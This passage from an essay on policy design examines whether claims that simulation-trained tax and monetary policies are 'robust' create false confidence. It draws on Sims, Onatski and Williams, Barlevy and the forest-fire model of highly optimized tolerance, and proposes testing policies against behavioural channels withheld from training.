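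Yang's review of earlier research suggests caution about generalising from the Philippine case. Studies of law enforcement usually found that little or no crime moved to other methods or places, and criminologists have even observed enforcement reducing crime beyond its target. A large shift was more likely in the Philippines because the government had restricted one method and left open another that was cheap to use once an importer had paid to set it up.

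The published record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers can study only the responses they can see. Yang could measure goods entering the export zones but not goods that avoided customs, and so considers the estimate of displacement too low. Carrillo and colleagues could observe false costs because firms had to enter them on a form. A scheme that leaves no record may be mistaken for honest behaviour. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the published record gives no reliable estimate of how often new responses occur.

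The three cases show that new responses can be foreseeable. Ecuadorian firms used an existing line on the tax form, and the rules of the Philippine inspection programme exempted the export zones. While the Kansas bill was still before the legislature, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warned in *Proposed Kansas Tax Break for Pass-Through Profits Is Poorly Targeted* that it would create a new incentive for tax avoidance. A careful designer could have anticipated all three responses by reading the rules and asking accountants or customs brokers, much as the researchers in Kenya asked people how they would change their phone use.

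The response to the Kansas exemption looks easier to predict in hindsight than it was, because people remember the warnings that came true. Supporters also expected the exemption to attract people to the state and encourage investment, but the 2016 study found no significant change in migration and no sign of additional investment by sole proprietors. A designer who had listed every plausible response in 2012 would have included migration and investment too, without knowing which responses to take seriously.

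Even a known response can be hard to estimate. The Tax Foundation's *Kansas May Drop Pass-Through Exclusion After Revenue Projections Miss Mark Again* reports that the exemption cost far more than the state had projected, partly because the projections left out 53,000 farmers. The Tax Foundation, a research group that had warned about avoidance in 2012, later qualified parts of its account. If the point about the farmers is right, some of the error came from miscounting who was eligible rather than from new behaviour.

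The number of new businesses was also misleading. According to the Tax Foundation's *Reexamining Kansas Pass-Through Carve-Out*, business registrations rose by 11 per cent between 2012 and 2014, but few people appear to have reported business income for the first time. A designer who checked a simulator against registrations would have mistaken tax avoidance for business growth.

Researchers could better estimate how often new responses occur by starting from a list of reforms drawn up before anyone knew their results, such as every tax change in one country over ten years. For each reform, they would record which responses the official forecast allowed for, then check what people did. They would have to include the reforms where nothing unexpected happened.

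## Whether robustness claims create false confidence

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often people respond to a reform in ways its designers did not model. A government that adopts a policy trained on a family of models must therefore judge how far to trust it, and the word "robust" may sway that judgement. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims argued that the word could make the judgement worse. He was criticising economists who had begun to choose interest-rate rules by their worst result across a set of models, a method borrowed from engineering called robust control.

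### What the robust interest-rate rules left out

These economists started from one model of the economy and asked what would happen if its coefficients were somewhat wrong. Sims thought that other unknowns mattered more, including whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run and the danger of a deflationary spiral. A central bank normally fights falling prices by cutting its interest rate, but it can't cut much below zero. Once the rate gets there, control of prices in effect passes to the politicians who set taxes and spending, and they may make matters worse. The three studies Sims reviewed all used linear models, in which nothing stops the interest rate from falling to minus 5 per cent, and ignored the role of fiscal policy in determining prices.

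If economists vary only the convenient parts of a model, the robust rule stays close to the rule for the original model. Sims warned that economists could be "misled by the rhetoric of robustness" into neglecting deviations that are technically inconvenient or controversial. The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero from late 2008 to late 2015, so the zero bound turned out to matter a great deal. That doesn't show that research on robust rules led anyone to overlook it.

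Sims also shows how a way of writing a model can hide the effect of uncertainty. Suppose a policy x has to offset a problem of size y, and each unit of policy removes a units of the problem. The policymaker wants y − a·x to be as close to zero as possible but knows only that a has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The policy with the smallest expected squared error is

x = y · 1/(1² + 0.25) = 0.8 · y

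If y is normally 10 and rises to 11, the policymaker should set x at 8.8. Someone who ignored the uncertainty would set it at 11. But the robust-control studies described only departures from normal conditions. An analyst who does the same takes the normal policy of 10 as given and applies the factor of 0.8 only to the increase in y, which gives 10.8. Uncertainty then seems to lower x by 0.2, when it should lower x by 2.2.

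### The same argument applied to parameter randomization

A designer who randomizes parameters must first decide which ones to vary. The elasticity of income is an obvious choice because it is already a number in the program and economists have published many estimates of it. Modelling the relabelling of income would require a second tax base, a cost for each taxpayer and new code, with little data for any of it. Controversy can also discourage a designer from including a response. Sims observed that when people argue publicly about something uncertain, economists hesitate to put probabilities on it and tend to assert their own view instead. If politicians disagree about whether high earners would emigrate, a designer may assume that nobody leaves.

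In the relabelling example, a designer who assumes a single elasticity of 0.3 sets a tax rate of 0.77. Training on the chosen range, by averaging over elasticities from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the rate only to about 0.78.

The designer then tests the tax, usually over the same range of elasticities. The rate of 0.78 raises between 0.366 and 0.670, depending on the elasticity, so the designer can truthfully report that it performs acceptably for every value tested. An official who reads that the tax is "robust to uncertainty about behaviour" may take this to include tax avoidance. Yet if people can relabel their income, the rate of 0.78 raises no more than the rate of 0.77, and both raise far less than 0.366. The robustness claim therefore gives the official a reason to worry less about a tax that has barely changed.

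### When robust training makes the policy worse

That official trusts an ordinary policy too much. Robust training can also produce a worse policy, and this harm is easier to test. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, give an example from monetary policy. They used a small model of the American economy with one equation for inflation and one for the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. They computed an "extremely robust" interest-rate rule, which guards against errors of any pattern and almost any size. It raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for every point of inflation and by 1.41 points for every point of the output gap. A version of the Taylor rule raises it by only 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively.

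Onatski and Williams next re-estimated the model with a few extra lags and looked for coefficients that would make each rule fail. The extremely robust rule destabilized the economy with some coefficients inside the 20 per cent confidence region, which contains only values very close to the best estimates. The Taylor rule kept the economy stable throughout the 60 per cent region.

The robust rule failed because the researchers had limited the total size of the errors but hadn't let them depend on the policy. Suppose a bank is wrong by 0.2 about how much a one-point rise in the interest rate reduces output. It will misjudge output by 0.2 if it moves the rate by one point, and by 0.6 if it moves the rate by three. An aggressive rule therefore makes the errors larger, and the calculation left that out. Small changes in coefficients were enough to make the rule fail, without any new kind of human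 response.

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle suggest that fragility of this kind is common in systems designed for high performance. They argue that such systems cope well with the disturbances their designers expected but are "hypersensitive" to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. Their model is a forest on a grid. A spark lands on one site, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. Planting more trees raises the yield but lets fires spread further, so the best design puts firebreaks around the places where sparks often land and leaves large unbroken blocks of trees elsewhere.

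A strip of 100 trees with room for one firebreak shows the effect. Suppose 90 per cent of sparks land among the first 10 trees and the rest are spread evenly over the other 90. The best place for the break is after the tenth tree, and the average fire then burns 18 trees. If sparks start to land evenly along the whole strip with the break still there, the average fire burns 82 trees. A break in the middle would have limited every fire to 50 trees.

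Carlson and Doyle stress that their model doesn't represent any real system, and they say designers can protect against further hazards by accepting some loss of yield. Later work on the model also suggests that the fragility is avoidable. Newman and Girvan show in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that a designer who accepts a somewhat lower average yield can make disastrous fires rare. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues divide the forest among several owners, each acting in their own interest. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest withstands the expected sparks without being very fragile when the pattern of sparks changes.

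Taxpayers deliberately look for gaps in a tax schedule. A closely tuned schedule may also give them more gaps to find, as the AI Economist's did when high earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income.

### Is a policy trained on one model any safer?

A defender of robust training can reply that the alternative is usually a policy trained on one model, which is no better prepared for surprises. In the strip of trees, a designer who is certain that the spark will land on the fifth site leaves that site empty and plants everywhere else. If sparks instead land evenly along the strip, the average fire burns about 90 trees, compared with 82 under the design made for a range of sparks. The single-model tax rate of 0.77 also does nothing to discourage relabelling.

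This is a good reply to the claim that robust training makes policies worse in general. It doesn't apply to particular failures, such as the extremely robust interest-rate rule that did worse than a simple rule anyone could have used. It also doesn't address Sims's concern about what people believe about a policy. Two equally fragile taxes can do different amounts of damage if the government watches only one closely.

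Barlevy answers several other objections to worst-case policies. Critics say these policies prepare for very unlikely cases, but someone who can't assign probabilities has no basis for calling a case unlikely. Sims objects that a worst-case decision-maker can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Barlevy treats this as a matter of taste, since a policymaker who understands the problem may still prefer to guard against the worst. Barlevy also shows that whether worst-case policies react strongly to news depends on the model, although early studies gave the impression that they always do. Under the worst-case criterion, a central bank should leave its interest rate alone if it doesn't know whether a higher rate will raise or lower its target variable.

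These are reasonable defences of the criterion, but they don't address what the set of models leaves out. Barlevy's own example shows why that matters. A hiker has walked one mile into a forest from a long straight road, fallen asleep and forgotten which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point finds the road within 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case finds it within about 6.40 miles. Both guarantees hold because the road must touch a circle of known size. If the hiker had walked two miles into the forest, neither would hold.

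Barlevy acknowledges that economists have no such circle. They choose a benchmark model and a maximum distance from it, and both choices are partly arbitrary. They can make these choices less arbitrary by keeping only the models that past data can't easily reject. That would help with an elasticity, but it would not exclude any loophole that nobody has used yet, because past data are consistent with all such loopholes.

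### Estimating how wrong the model is

Onatski and Williams address the problem of arbitrary choices by measuring the reference model's errors on past data and fitting a second model to them. This second model lets the errors depend on earlier inflation, output and interest rates, and it also covers errors in the economic data that a central bank sees at the time. Sampling from it produces thousands of alternative economies that are consistent with the past data. Onatski and Williams then look for the interest-rate rule with the lowest average loss across these economies, or the lowest worst-case loss over a related set.

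The best rule depends heavily on which kind of error they include. The table gives the rules with the lowest average loss.

| Source of uncertainty | Response to one point of inflation | Response to one point of the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Coefficients and lags | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| Persistence of shocks | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Quality of current data | 3.12 | 1.26 |

A central bank that is unsure of its model's coefficients should respond to inflation less than half as strongly as one that is unsure of its data. Readers therefore learn little from the label "robust" unless the designer specifies what the rule is robust to.

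Measuring errors answers part of Sims's criticism, because the data now determine how much each coefficient varies and the researchers combine several kinds of uncertainty instead of choosing the easiest. But the method uses only errors that the reference model has already made, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has used. Onatski and Williams also leave open how to choose the reference model. Theirs is still linear and assumes that the public forms expectations only from the past, so it omits the zero bound that Sims complained about and the changes in expectations that worried Lucas.

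Sims himself comes closest to answering his charge. He welcomes worst-case calculations as a tool for assessing uncertainty and objects only to using them in place of that assessment. A policymaker can work out which beliefs would justify a robust policy and then ask whether they are plausible. For example, a tax rate of 0.667 is the worst-case choice for elasticities up to 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.5, this rate raises more on average than a rate just under 0.45 only when the chance of a relabelling scheme is below about 22 per cent. A finance minister who thinks the chance is higher than that has a reason to reject the rate. But the minister can make this check only after someone has mentioned relabelling.

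### Do people trust robust policies too much?

Sims warns of false confidence but gives no data on how often it occurs, and neither does Barlevy, nor do Onatski and Williams. The idea that robustness claims make governments less watchful therefore rests on its plausibility, and there are reasons to doubt it. Sims himself thought economists' dogmatic assumptions generally do little harm because people know economists make them and allow for it. Barlevy mentions an argument by Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent that fear of bad outcomes helps explain why the Federal Reserve's policy committee seems to ignore its staff's forecasts, although it knows they are good. If Ellison and Sargent are right, at least some policymakers are unlikely to become less watchful because of a model.

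An experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could show officials the same tax proposal and test results, then tell half of them that the policy is robust to behavioural uncertainty and tell the other half which parameters the designer varied. They could then ask each official when to review the tax and how much to spend on audits.

If a robustness claim makes a government less vigilant, the loss could outweigh what robust training gains. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5. The worst-case rate of 0.667 then raises 0.385 a year, while the single-model rate of 0.77 raises 0.369, so the robust tax gains about 0.08 over five years. But suppose the government would review the single-model tax after one year and the robust one only after five. If people relabel, either tax raises 0.148 a year until a review leads the government to cut the rate to just under 0.45, which raises 0.334 a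 year. Waiting four more years for that review loses about 0.74 in revenue. On these figures, the robust tax is the worse choice if the chance of relabelling is above roughly one in ten. If the government reviewed both taxes after one year, the robust tax would be at least as good whether or not people relabel. The government should therefore keep the early review rather than give up robust training.

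### How researchers word their claims

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* is more careful than most papers in this field, but it still shows how a claim can go beyond what was tested. The researchers trained policies for the COVID-19 pandemic in a simulation of the United States, where states chose how strict their restrictions were and the federal government chose how much to pay people. Welfare at the federal level was 4.7 per cent higher than under the policies governments had actually used.

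To test robustness, the researchers varied how strongly restrictions affect unemployment and virus transmission. The learned policies kept their advantage in most combinations and lost it when both effects were strongly altered. The abstract accurately describes this as robustness to "calibration errors". The section on the test goes further and calls such changes a proxy for several problems, potentially including "model misspecification".

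The researchers list as a limitation that people may tire of restrictions and comply less with a second lockdown, whereas in the simulation a given level of restrictions always has the same effect. Halving that effect throughout the simulation weakens the first lockdown as much as the second, so no combination in the test could represent a public that obeys at first and then stops.

To their credit, the researchers name structural misspecification as a source of uncertainty, say that real policies would need continuous re-calibration, and decline to endorse their learned policies for actual use. But these caveats are in the body of the paper, while "robust" is in the title and abstract. The AI Economist's claim to escape the Lucas critique is also easy to quote without its warnings. In their abstract, Agrawal and colleagues don't identify the shifts they call unforeseen. Björkegren and colleagues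 improved their title by dropping "Manipulation-Proof" from it.

### What a warranted claim would state

A claim of robustness should list the actions that the simulated people could take and the beliefs they could hold. For example, a designer could say that the tax rate of 0.667 raises at least 0.385 if people see the tax, respond only by earning and reporting less, and have an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.5. An official could then see that the claim doesn't cover relabelling, hidden income or emigration.

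The designer should also report an out-of-family test, which withholds a whole channel from training. They would program relabelling into the simulator, switch it off while the policy trains and switch it on for the test. Here revenue would fall from 0.385 to 0.148, and the designer would publish both figures. They would then naturally add relabelling to the training and lower the rate. Because the new policy has trained on relabelling, its success against relabelling is no longer evidence that it can withstand new responses. To get more evidence, the designer could withhold each known channel in turn, such as delaying income or moving it abroad, and report how often the resulting policies failed. This estimate would still be optimistic if known channels are easier to withstand than unknown ones.

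After adopting the policy, a government could introduce it in stages, but a small trial may not trigger the response it is meant to detect. Suppose that a tax scheme costs an adviser £1 million to develop and each client pays £100 for it. The adviser needs 10,000 clients to break even, so nobody would develop the scheme for a trial with 5,000 taxpayers. The government would have to run a larger trial or pay advisers to look for schemes during the small one.

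The model family can help with monitoring because it predicts a range for revenue. At a rate of 0.667, elasticities from 0.1 to 0.5 imply revenue between 0.385 and 0.597. If revenue were 0.148 and the government had ruled out a recession, it would know that something outside the family had happened. A wider family makes such events harder to detect. A government that considered elasticities up to 1.4 plausible would see nothing unusual in revenue of 0.148 and might conclude that people had simply cut their hours. Governments should therefore also watch for signs of particular responses, such as a rise in capital gains among people whose wages have fallen.

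The government should decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the policy, since officials may be reluctant to admit failure later. Withdrawal works best if it comes early. In the earlier example based on the Philippine reform, stricter inspection drove an importer into an export zone at a fixed cost of 20. Once the importer has paid that cost, staying in the zone is worth 40, while splitting shipments under the old inspection rules is worth only 25. If the government then restores those rules, the importer stays in the zone and the government goes on collecting 20 in duties instead of the original 50.
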